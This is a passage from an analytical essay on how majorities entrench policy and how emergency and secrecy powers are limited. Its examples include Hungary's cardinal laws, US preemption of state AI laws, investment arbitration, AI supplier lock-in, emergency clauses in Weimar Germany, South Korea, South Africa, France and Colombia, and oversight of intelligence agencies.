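This argument is hard to limit, because nearly every policy creates beneficiaries who will defend it. Levinson and Sachs admit that once political obstacles count, entrenchment becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary politics. They also accept that some entrenchment is useful. A government that cannot easily break its promises can borrow more cheaply, and a climate policy that changed with every election would achieve little. When judging a particular case, it helps to ask how much a later majority would have to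 give up to get its way, and whether any government would realistically do so.

### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Hungary lets its parliament bind later parliaments, which American and British law forbids. Its constitution names subjects that parliament must regulate by "cardinal laws", which need the votes of two-thirds of the members present to pass or amend. Hungary has had such laws since the end of communism, and France, Austria and Croatia use similar ones. They were originally meant to make parties compromise on matters such as elections and the courts.

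After 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used cardinal laws much more widely. Its two-thirds majority let it pass these laws and a new constitution without any other party's support. In its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011), the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, counted more than 50 references to cardinal laws in the new text. The commission accepted special majorities for the core of basic rights, judicial guarantees and parliamentary procedure. It objected to them for family, social and tax policy, because elections matter less when a simple majority can decide fewer questions. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, thought the laws could be seen as an attempt to cement the ruling majority's preferences.

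Parliament now has 199 seats, so if everyone attends, a cardinal law needs 133 votes and 67 members can block it. Suppose a new party wins 115 seats on a promise to change a pension rule set by a cardinal law. It can form a government and pass ordinary statutes, but the defeated party, with the other 84 seats, can keep the old rule in force.

The two-thirds requirement formally treats all parties alike, since Fidesz also had to meet it to pass these laws. But Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with little more than half the vote, and later winners could not count on doing the same. The party that replaced it in 2026 did win two-thirds of the seats and can rewrite the laws.

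Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026), by the legal scholar Beáta Bakó, argues that requiring a two-thirds majority for cardinal laws no longer produces compromise, because each of the last five elections gave a single party two-thirds of the seats. Bakó would turn most cardinal laws into ordinary ones, but would require a referendum to change electoral law and the consent of local governments to any loss of their powers. These safeguards would make it harder for one party to rewrite the rules alone, though referendums can favour whoever controls the media.

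Suppose a governing party in such a system passes a cardinal law on AI that caps what developers must pay after an accident, lets them run their own safety tests and gives the head of the supervising office a twelve-year term. Five years later, criminals use a model to help shut down a port, and a party that promises independent testing wins 58 percent of the seats. Its ministers can publish everything they know about the shutdown and refuse to buy untested models for public offices. But they cannot make developers accept independent tests, because the party that wrote the law still has enough votes to block an amendment.

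The same device could protect a strict law. A party that expected heavy lobbying might put compulsory testing into a cardinal law so that the next government could not quietly drop it. This is the best argument for formal entrenchment in AI policy, and it resembles the argument for independent central banks. But the details of AI rules go out of date quickly. If the law set the computing power above which a model must be tested, and smaller models then became just as dangerous, a third of parliament could keep the useless threshold in place. A legislature set on entrenchment would do less harm by protecting the duty to test and publish than by protecting the numbers.

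### When national law displaces state law

Repealing an ordinary federal statute requires a two-thirds vote in Congress only if the president vetoes the repeal. But a federal law can preempt state laws, which prevents a state's voters from setting their own rules on a subject, however large their majority. If Congress preempted state AI laws, a national majority could still change the rule, but Coloradans who disliked it could no longer change it through their state government.

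Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate removed the first attempt from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and a defence bill later passed without the second. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that pursued the same aim without Congress. It contained four main instructions:

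- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make the states on it ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Agencies had to consider giving other grants only to states that pass no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding promise not to enforce the one they have.
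- The president's advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The draft bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* points out that these exemptions apply only to the bill. The order does not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

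Only Congress can preempt state law, and the centre, a liberal think tank, calls the order unlawful for that reason. But the order itself cancels no state law, and the government may ask a judge to strike one down. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, advised its clients in June that state AI laws would remain enforceable until courts or Congress acted. The order mainly makes it more expensive for states to keep their laws. A state that keeps a law on the commerce secretary's list may lose money and spend years in court, even if it eventually wins.

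In Colorado, for example, a 2024 law required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by software used in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. Two weeks later the federal government asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended differences between groups but exempted software that discriminates to increase diversity.

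The state gave way before any judge ruled on that argument. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the government in asking for a pause, because the legislature might soon change the law. The court agreed, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires documentation and gives consumers certain rights when software materially influences an important decision about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

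Colorado politicians had their own reasons to repeal the state's AI law, apart from any pressure from Washington. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that Polis had publicly supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, so he needed little persuading, and the legislature had amended the law before. The lawsuit may still have affected the replacement law's timing and content, since it drops many of the provisions that xAI attacked. Coloradans can elect a legislature that restores those provisions, though that legislature should expect another lawsuit.

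Congress could go much further than the president. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would preempt state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the preemption would cover laws on AI development, and the draft would also extend the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035. Opinion in Congress has since moved, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none of the three major proposals on frontier AI would override stronger state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state rules.

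There is a good democratic argument for federal preemption of state AI laws. Developers can hardly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rule for everyone. Texans then live under a law made by Californian legislators whom they cannot vote out, while Congress answers to voters in both states. The White House adds that fifty different sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford the lawyers needed to comply with them all. If Congress writes a national standard after an open debate, people who wanted stricter rules have lost a vote and can still campaign to change the standard.

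The argument is much weaker if Congress forbids state rules and writes none of its own. Voters who want safety tests then have no existing rule to improve and no state legislature to ask. They must get a bill through the House and Senate, with either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. They also can't point to a state that is trying the tests to show whether they work. Politicians in both parties have doubts about this. The Center for American Progress cites Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who was alarmed by reports of the executive order, and EPIC notes that 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed a ban on state rules.

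How Congress words the law therefore matters a great deal. It could delay preemption until a federal standard takes effect, or it could set a national minimum and let states go beyond it. Having preemption expire after three years would be less good but still useful, because states would then regain their power unless Congress voted for an extension. But three years is a long time in AI, and the companies that benefited would lobby hard for one.

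### Contracts and investment treaties

A government's promise to a company is often harder to undo than a statute. American courts usually let a later government break an earlier one's contract but make it pay damages. Levinson and Sachs quote a warning that opponents of regulation could exploit this by promising to cover companies' costs from any future rules. Suppose a city attracts a data centre by promising to reimburse the owner for any new water or noise limits imposed over the next thirty years. A later council could still impose limits, but residents would have to pay the company each time.

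Such promises have a legitimate purpose, because companies are reluctant to spend billions on a building if the next council can change the terms without compensating them. A company that feels safe from such changes may also accept a smaller tax break. Investment treaties offer similar protection to foreign companies. Under many of them, an investor who thinks a government has treated it unfairly can bypass the national courts and take its claim to a panel of arbitrators. The panel normally awards money rather than ordering the government to repeal anything.

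Germany's exit from nuclear power is a useful example because voters changed direction more than once. A 2002 law required the country's reactors to close gradually. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of twelve years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government reversed that decision, closing eight reactors at once and scheduling the other nine to close by the end of 2022.

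Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, had stakes in two of the closed reactors. In 2012 it brought a claim for about €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. That claim went to international arbitrators, while German operators sued in German courts. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld the closures but said the operators deserved compensation for some wasted investments and for electricity they had lost the right to produce.

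In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion altogether, and they dropped their claims. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, roughly 30 percent of what it had asked for, and the arbitrators never decided its case. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

The Energy Charter Treaty did not stop Germany from changing its energy policy. The compensation came to about €29 per resident, which a rich country can pay, but the same cost might have stopped a poorer country or one less sure of its decision. It is unclear how much of the money was due to the treaty, because German companies that could not use it were compensated too. Treaty protection can also continue after a country leaves. Germany left in December 2023, but a clause in the treaty covers existing investments for another twenty years. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled out such claims by investors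 from one member state against another, though a Japanese investor, for example, could still try one.

An AI company would need to clear several hurdles to bring a similar claim.

| What the company must show | Cancelled data centre | Banned model |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty between its home country and the host | Depends on who owns the site | Depends on who owns the model |
| An investment in the host country | Land, buildings and machines clearly count | Doubtful if the company only sells access from servers abroad |
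| Unfair treatment or a broken promise | Plausible if officials approved the site in writing and then withdrew approval without a good reason | Difficult if the ban covers all similar models and rests on evidence of danger |
| A loss it can measure | Construction costs are easy to prove | Lost future profits are speculative |

The biggest hurdle may be finding a treaty to claim under. The United States has no agreement of this kind with Germany or with the EU as a whole, so an American developer would have to claim through a subsidiary in another country. Philip Morris tried this against Australia's plain-packaging law for cigarettes by moving its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary. Arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2015 because the company had reorganised when it could already foresee the dispute. A year later another panel rejected its claim against Uruguay's cigarette warnings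 and ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

These cases suggest that a government could ban a dangerous model without paying compensation if it treated competitors alike and kept good evidence. Cancelling a data centre is riskier, especially if a minister had promised the site electricity for twenty years. Even a claim that fails can delay other governments. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would introduce plain tobacco packaging, but waited to see how the cases against Australia went and didn't pass the law until 2016. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

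### Trade clauses on source code

Some trade agreements limit what information a government can demand from companies. In the agreement that took effect in 2020, the United States, Mexico and Canada promised not to demand the source code of each other's software, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of sale or use. This protects companies from governments that might pass their code to local competitors. It covers only foreign companies, so it doesn't limit what Congress can ask American developers to disclose.

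Under an exception to the clause, a regulator or court may require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding, with safeguards against leaks. Canada could therefore demand the code of an American model involved in an accident. A Canadian law that required every foreign developer to submit its code before selling anything would be harder to defend. The government could argue that each review was a specific inspection, or rely on the agreement's exceptions for security and public safety. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as source code, since no engineer wrote them.

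A breach could let the United States raise tariffs in response, but it would not cancel the Canadian law. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower clause that covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Governments can also change their minds about such promises. In October 2023 the United States stopped asking for a source code clause in World Trade Organization talks, partly to leave Congress free to regulate technology companies.

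### Dependence on a few suppliers

A government can usually estimate what breaking a contract or treaty will cost, but it may not know how badly it depends on an AI supplier until it tries to leave. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, identifies several points at which an outsider could put pressure on a state: the supply of advanced chips, the few companies that rent out large computers, and access to the models themselves. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so they have to buy one.

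When a company cuts off chips or computing power, the government at least knows that someone is pressing it. The draft's more original argument is that a ministry that buys a model for its speed also gets the developer's values. Developers train each model to follow written principles about which requests to refuse, which advice to give and which views to treat as reasonable. A company's staff abroad may then decide, for example, how bluntly to warn a claimant about fraud, without any minister having considered the question. This can happen even when the model works exactly as its developer intended.

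Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that governments have some control over the models they use. A ministry can write its own instructions for a model or train it further, and developers revise their principles when customers and regulators object. The original settings matter most in offices that lack the skill or authority to change them. Human contractors also bring their own values to public work, but a minister can question a consultant about the choices she made in drafting a welfare policy, and she cannot draft policy for dozens of countries at once, as a model could.

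Models whose weights anyone can download offer a way out. A country with enough computers can run and adapt such a model itself, and its neighbours can use the result. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that the chips still come from a few companies, that commercial suppliers offer better support and guarantees, and that somebody still has to decide whose values the adapted model should follow. They point to experiments in which a representative group of citizens drafted a model's principles. The resulting models were about as safe as the developers' own versions and showed less bias.

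A government's dependence on one AI company is less serious if another can replace it. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he evidently believed that they could manage without them. A judge blocked the ban, so its effects never became fully clear. But switching models still leaves the government dependent on AI, and a majority that wants to end automation altogether would find that harder.

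A hypothetical disability benefits office receives 400,000 claims a year. It once employed about 900 caseworkers, who each decided about 450 a year. An AI system now decides nearly all claims, and 40 caseworkers remain. A new party wins the election after promising to return these decisions to people. In its first week, it repeals the law behind the system and gives the supplier three months' notice.

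Training a caseworker takes nine months, and an experienced one can train five people at a time. The 40 who remain can therefore train 200 people in the first nine months, and the enlarged staff can train the other 650 or so in the next nine. The office will be back to full strength after a year and a half, but the contract ends after three months. About 500,000 claims will arrive in between, and staff who are busy training will decide only a fraction of them, so disabled people would wait many months for money they need for rent.

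The minister will almost certainly ask the supplier to stay, so the system will go on deciding claims even though Parliament has changed the law. A competitor would need years of case records, which the first supplier may hold in a format that only its own software can read. The supplier will know that the minister has no alternative, and it can ask for a higher price or a longer contract.

An earlier government could have avoided much of this. It could have required the supplier to hand over records in a common format and to keep working on the old terms for two years after notice. It could also have left a tenth of the claims with about 90 human caseworkers, who could train 450 more in the first nine months. But software does this work more cheaply, so a finance ministry looking for savings would probably cut the posts unless a statute required them.

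## Constitutional limits on emergencies and secrecy that held or failed

Limits on emergency power have to be in place before anyone needs them. At least 172 national constitutions contain rules for emergencies, according to *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2024), her testimony to the US Senate for the Brennan Center, a law institute in New York. The American constitution has no such system, so presidents rely on statutes.

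Governments have tested several of these rules in real crises, or found ways round them.

| Rule | Who starts the emergency | When it lapses | Who can stop it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimar Germany, Article 48 (1919) | President, with a minister's signature | No fixed date | Majority of parliament |
| South Korea, Article 77 (1987) | President | No fixed date | Majority of all members of the National Assembly |
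| South Africa, section 37 (1996) | President, under an act of Parliament | 21 days, then up to three months per extension | Any competent court |
| France, law of 1955 | Cabinet | 12 days, then a date that parliament sets by statute | Parliament, by statute |
| Colombia, Article 213 (1991) | President and all ministers | 90 days, extendable twice | Constitutional Court |
| Germany, state of defence (1968) | Two-thirds of the votes in parliament, with the upper house's consent | No fixed date | Majority of parliament, with the upper house's consent |

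### Parliaments that can end an emergency

Weimar Germany and South Korea both let a majority in parliament end emergency measures. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution allowed the president to take whatever steps he thought necessary when public order was in danger, including using troops and suspending seven named rights. He had to inform the Reichstag, the lower house, at once and cancel any measure it rejected. But Article 25 also let him dissolve the Reichstag, as long as an election followed within 60 days.

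In July 1930 Heinrich Brüning, a chancellor without a majority, lost a vote on his budget plans, and President Hindenburg enacted them by decree. The Reichstag voted on 18 July to cancel the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and issued an expanded decree eight days later, when no parliament was sitting to cancel it. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, who had led the opposition to the decree, then tolerated Brüning's decrees because another dissolution would probably have helped the Nazis again. By 1932 the Reichstag was passing five laws a year while the president issued some sixty emergency decrees.

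Article 48 of the Weimar constitution depended on the president's good faith. It had worked better for years under Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, who used it more than a hundred times. It helped his government survive hyperinflation and Hitler's failed putsch in 1923, and the general who received emergency powers that autumn gave them up within months.

Hindenburg used Article 48 again for the Reichstag Fire Decree of 28 February 1933, which suspended basic rights. Gowder (2019), in *We Must Restrain Emergency Presidential Powers*, describes the decree as handing Hitler absolute power. This slightly overstates its effect, since Hitler still needed the Enabling Act of March to make laws without parliament. Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag four weeks before the fire, so again nobody could vote to cancel the decree.

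South Korea's 1987 constitution removed the president's power to dissolve the National Assembly. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Joh (2025) reports that a lawyer for Yoon said he would not have needed to do so if he had still had that power (*Symposium on South Korea’s Martial Law Declaration Part 1*). Under Article 77, the president "shall comply" if a majority of all Assembly members asks for martial law to end (English text published by UNHCR).

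President Yoon of South Korea went on television at 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024 to declare martial law. The army's first decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, although the constitution lets martial law restrict only the executive, the courts and certain rights. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers landed by helicopter around midnight, according to Won, in *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea*. Of the 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law shortly after 1 a.m. Yoon did not respond for more than three hours. The Speaker repeated the demand at 4 a.m., and Yoon agreed at 4:27.

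The wording alone cannot explain this, because President Syngman Rhee had faced a similar rule in 1952. He declared martial law during the Korean War, and his military police began arresting opposition members of the Assembly. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that American diplomats believed he was trying to deny the Assembly the quorum it needed to end martial law. The Assembly still voted to end it, by 96 to 3, according to Time's *The Allies Tough Stuff*, but Rhee ignored the vote. The members later approved the constitutional amendment he wanted, under military siege and with no votes against.

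In 2024, by contrast, thousands of people surrounded the National Assembly and slowed the soldiers down, while staff barricaded the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers. Reporters and ordinary people broadcast it live. *2024 Martial Law in South Korea* (Yun 2024) describes how the Speaker climbed over the fence and then patiently followed procedure, opening the session at 12:47 a.m. as soldiers were coming through the windows. A procedural flaw in a hurried vote might have given Yoon an excuse to ignore it. *Testing Democratic Resilience* (Won 2025) adds that many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted.

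The last election also mattered, because it had given Yoon's opponents a large majority that April. Only 18 members of his own party went to the chamber, while about 50 stayed at party headquarters and missed the vote, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote*. The other 172 members present already exceeded the 151 the rule required. If Yoon's party had held the majority, martial law would have continued unless dozens of his allies had voted against him.

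The Assembly has since repaired part of the rule with a July 2025 law that stops the authorities from keeping members out of the Assembly under martial law and lets even detained members attend, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Year Ago and the Challenges We Face Today*. Daily Maverick's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* (2026) reports that a proposed amendment would have gone further, cancelling martial law automatically if the Assembly rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. A president who kept members out could then have prolonged martial law by only two days.

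The May 2026 vote on that amendment needed 191 members, but Yoon's old party boycotted it and only 178 attended, according to Son's *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea* (2026). The two-thirds requirement stops a president's party from rewriting the constitution alone, but it also let Yoon's old party block a reform. *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (The Korea Times, 2026) shows that President Lee Jae Myung was still promising constitutional safeguards on the second anniversary of the martial law declaration.

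### Expiry dates and rising majorities

Under section 37 of South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends automatically after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time and only after a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of the 400 members, and every later one needs 60 percent, or 240 members. Courts can review the declaration, each extension and anything the government does under them. The drafters wrote these limits after the apartheid government had ruled under states of emergency for most of the period from 1985 to 1990.

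No government has declared an emergency under section 37 since. The rule may have discouraged abuse, but South African governments have also handled crises by other means. In March 2020 a minister declared a "state of disaster" over Covid-19 under an ordinary 2002 statute, which let her renew it every month by publishing a notice, with no vote in parliament. It lasted 750 days and brought a strict lockdown and bans on selling alcohol and tobacco.

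The governing African National Congress held 230 seats at the time, ten short of 60 percent, so under section 37 it would have needed votes from other parties from about July 2020. Nobody has shown that ministers chose the disaster law to avoid this, and they had a respectable legal reason to choose it. A state of disaster does not let the government suspend constitutional rights, so people could still challenge each regulation under the full bill of rights. Even so, a strict emergency clause achieves little if an ordinary statute gives the government many of the same powers on easier terms.

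Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, took South Africa's rule further in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He would let a president act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then keep the emergency going for two or three months. After that, each two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60 percent, then 70, then 80 for every later one. Ackerman expected a government to win early votes easily while people were frightened, but thought a growing minority would be able to block extensions as the fear faded.

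France offers a rough test of this idea. Its cabinet declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. Under a 1955 law, only parliament could extend it beyond 12 days, and parliament did so six times. The table compares the votes in the National Assembly with Ackerman's thresholds, counting each extension as one of his two-month steps, although several lasted longer.

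| Vote | For and against | Share of votes cast | Share of all 577 members | Ackerman's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551–6 | 99% | 95% | Majority |
| February 2016 | 212–31 | 87% | 37% | 60% |
| May 2016 | 46–20 | 69.7% | 8% | 70% |
| July 2016 | 489–26 | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| December 2016 | 288–32 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| July 2017 | 137–13 | 91% | 24% | 80% |

If the thresholds applied to votes cast, Ackerman's rule would have stopped the emergency once, in May 2016, by a fraction of a percentage point. If they applied to all members, as in South Africa, the rule would have stopped the emergency in February 2016, but the government would surely have brought in more of its members if it had needed their votes. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that the emergency would soon end. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and the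 next extension passed with 95 percent of the votes. Requiring a larger majority for each extension works if fear fades steadily, but a new attack restores it.

The emergency powers let officials search homes without a judge's warrant and put people under house arrest. Officials carried out more than 4,000 searches. During the 2015 Paris climate summit, they also put about two dozen climate activists who had nothing to do with terrorism under house arrest.

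France ended the emergency on 1 November 2017, two days after President Macron signed a statute that put milder versions of the main powers into ordinary law. The statute let officials confine a suspect to his town instead of his home, and it required a judge's approval for searches. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

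Officials once had to justify these powers every few months, but the powers no longer need any renewal. A defender could still call this the right result, because Parliament debated the powers openly, softened them and gave a judge a role, and a later majority can repeal them. The same 1955 law had worked much better in 2005, when the government used it against riots in the suburbs, which, unlike a campaign of terrorism, end at a recognisable moment. The government lifted that emergency early the following January, weeks before it would have expired.

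### Thirty-day limits in American bills and state laws

American reformers want a version of the South African rule. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which members of Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2019, would end an emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it. An approved emergency would last up to a year, and each renewal would need another vote.

The bill would shift the burden of finding votes from an emergency's opponents to its supporters. Congress now needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency against the president's wishes, and it fell short of that over Donald Trump's border emergency in 2019. Under the bill, a majority in either house could have ended that emergency by withholding its approval. The Supreme Court's ruling against legislative vetoes would not prevent this, because Congress would be declining to pass a measure rather than cancelling the president's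 act on its own.

The idea has support in both parties. One House committee passed the bill unanimously, according to JURIST's *The Art of Nonviolent Reform* (2025), but Congress has not enacted it. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, was still urging Congress to act in November 2026. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), he accused presidents of trying to turn emergency powers into blank checks. He and a co-author, Joshua Braver, also want closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

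The bill might change less than its supporters hope. According to Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations anyway, though presidents might declare fewer emergencies or end them sooner. The 2019 version also exempted emergencies that rest only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Goitein explained on the site Good Authority that Congress did not want to vote on more than thirty sanctions programmes. In later testimony, she proposed that Congress approve sanctions as a package.

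The bill would also leave standing powers unchanged. Goitein calls some of these "pseudo-emergency" powers because Congress clearly meant them for extraordinary situations but did not require an emergency declaration. A 30-day limit on declared emergencies would therefore not have applied to the commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

Some states have already tried short time limits on emergency powers. After Covid-19, fifteen passed laws restricting their governors' powers, and in a sixteenth, Michigan, a court restricted them at the legislature's request. Schwab argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that these restrictions went too far. Some limits are as short as ten days. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders expire after 30 days unless the part-time legislature extends them. Schwab imagines a disaster, with tornadoes and a breached dam, in which federal help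 is at risk because legislators have not returned in time to vote. He also objects that some of these legislatures owed their majorities to gerrymandered districts, yet took power from an official elected by the whole state.

Schwab was general counsel of Pennsylvania, so he knows the work but has also been on the governor's side of the argument. Pennsylvania voters approved the new limit in a 2021 referendum, which makes it hard to call undemocratic. Schwab does not show that a shorter limit has yet ruined a disaster response, and he leaves the effects to future research. His objection is strongest for legislatures that, unlike Congress, meet only a few months a year. His main remedy, which would suit both kinds of legislature, is for an emergency declaration to summon the legislature automatically, so that an emergency could not lapse or go unreviewed just because legislators were away.

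The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests a later expiry date, 60 days into the next session of Congress, to give members time to write a proper law. That would be reasonable after a flood, but an order withdrawing an AI model could easily stay in force past the end of the model's commercial life.

### Automatic court review in Colombia

Colombia's old constitution let presidents declare a "state of siege", and the country was under one for much of the period from 1949 to 1991. The constitution of 1991 split this power into separate kinds of emergency, each with a time limit. For internal unrest, the president may declare an emergency of up to 90 days and extend it twice, the second time only with the Senate's approval.

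It also made judicial review of emergency decrees automatic. The government must send each decree to the Constitutional Court the day after issuing it, and if the government does not, the Court takes up the decree anyway. Nobody has to find a lawyer, prove an injury or risk offending the government to get a decree reviewed. The Court soon decided that it could also review the declaration of emergency itself, including whether the facts justified it.

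President Ernesto Samper declared an emergency in August 1995, citing violence across the country. The Court struck it down in October. The judges accepted that the violence was real but reasoned that it was a chronic problem the government should tackle by ordinary means. Two weeks later gunmen murdered Álvaro Gómez Hurtado, a former presidential candidate. Samper declared a new emergency, which the Court accepted. The legal scholar Rodrigo Uprimny estimated in 2003 that Colombians had spent about 80 percent of the 1980s under emergency rule, and less than 20 percent of the time since the Court took on this role. Other changes in the 1990s may explain part of the fall.

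Automatic review guarantees that somebody will contest an emergency, but the ruling may come too late. In December 2009, Colombian president Álvaro Uribe declared a 30-day emergency over health system finances and used it to create new taxes. The Constitutional Court struck down the declaration in April 2010, almost three months after the 30 days had run out, and let some of the taxes continue until that December so that hospitals would not lose the money.

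South Korea's Constitutional Court adopted a similar test, but without automatic review. It rejected Yoon's claim that martial law was a political question beyond its reach. Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, translates the test's central requirement as an "actual crisis", so a president may not act merely because he expects one. The judgment removed Yoon from office, but it came four months after martial law had ended.

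### Protecting parliament and the court

Germany's emergency amendments of 1968 were designed in response to the Weimar Republic's experience with emergency powers. They deal mainly with a "state of defence", which is an armed attack on the country or an imminent threat of one. The lower house decides whether one exists, by two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of its members, and the upper house, which represents the states, must consent. If parliament cannot meet, a committee of 32 members from the lower house and 16 from the upper house takes its place.

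The amendments also protect the institutions that could object. Nobody may dissolve the lower house during a state of defence, and if its term would expire during that period, it is extended until six months after the state of defence ends. The committee cannot amend the constitution, and it may change the law on the Constitutional Court only if the Court agrees that the change is needed to keep working. Parliament can repeal the committee's laws at any time. It can also end the state of defence by a simple majority, which is fewer votes than it needs to declare one.

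No German government has declared a state of defence, so these rules remain untested. The nearest test came in the autumn of 1977, when left-wing terrorists kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' association. The ordinary constitution held up in that parliament kept sitting and the Constitutional Court heard an urgent plea from Schleyer's son. He wanted the government to exchange prisoners for his father, and the court turned him down overnight.

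But for six weeks Chancellor Helmut Schmidt made the main decisions with a crisis group of ministers, security chiefs and party leaders that the constitution did not mention. Officials cut jailed terrorists off from their lawyers, and parliament passed a law allowing this a few days later. Including the opposition's leaders gave the group some legitimacy, but it also meant the people best placed to criticise its decisions had helped to make them.

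Ordinary criminal law can also protect a parliament. When a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026, it treated sending troops to the Assembly as the decisive act, rather than the unlawful declaration of martial law alone, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026).

### Overseeing secret agencies

Emergency clauses do little to limit powers that the public never hears about. In 1975 and 1976, congressional inquiries led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike found that American intelligence agencies had opened citizens' mail, copied their telegrams and harassed Martin Luther King. Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees in both houses and, in 1978, a special court to approve surveillance inside the United States. These bodies were meant to let a few trusted people see the secrets on everyone else's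 behalf.

The Senate committee's greatest success is probably its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001. Committee staff read millions of pages of CIA records, and in December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which found that the agency had tortured prisoners, gained little from it and misled its overseers. CIA employees improperly searched the committee's computers during the study. The committees failed over the bulk collection of phone records, which they knew about and tolerated for years before Edward Snowden revealed it.

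The surveillance court's record is similar. In 2011 one of its judges, John Bates, found that the National Security Agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that part of the programme unconstitutional, and the agency had to change it. But the court normally hears only the government's side, and by the end of 2012 it had approved more than 33,000 applications and refused 11. Its defenders point out that officials withdraw or rewrite weak applications before a judge rules on them, so the number of refusals understates the court's influence. Even so, a judge who hears only one side depends on that side's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign.

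Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and officials must publish its significant rulings where they can. Both rules are a response to secret law.

Germany's equivalent is a small panel of members of parliament, created in 1978 and written into the constitution in 2009. It meets in secret and can demand files, question staff and visit the agencies. In 2006 it published much of a retired judge's report on how the foreign intelligence service had spied on German journalists, and the government banned the practice. Yet for years the same service searched communications for terms supplied by the American NSA, some of them aimed at European governments and companies. The panel learned the extent of this only around 2015, after Snowden's leaks had prompted a separate parliamentary inquiry.

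Each of these bodies has done its best work when it had its own staff, looked at original records and could publish its findings, and has failed when it relied on the agency to report its own problems. Who chooses the overseers also matters. Candidates for the German panel need the votes of a majority of parliament, and other parties have used this rule to keep out the far-right AfD. The other parties had reasons to fear leaks, but a governing majority could use the same rule to exclude any opposition party.

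### What the cross-country statistics can tell

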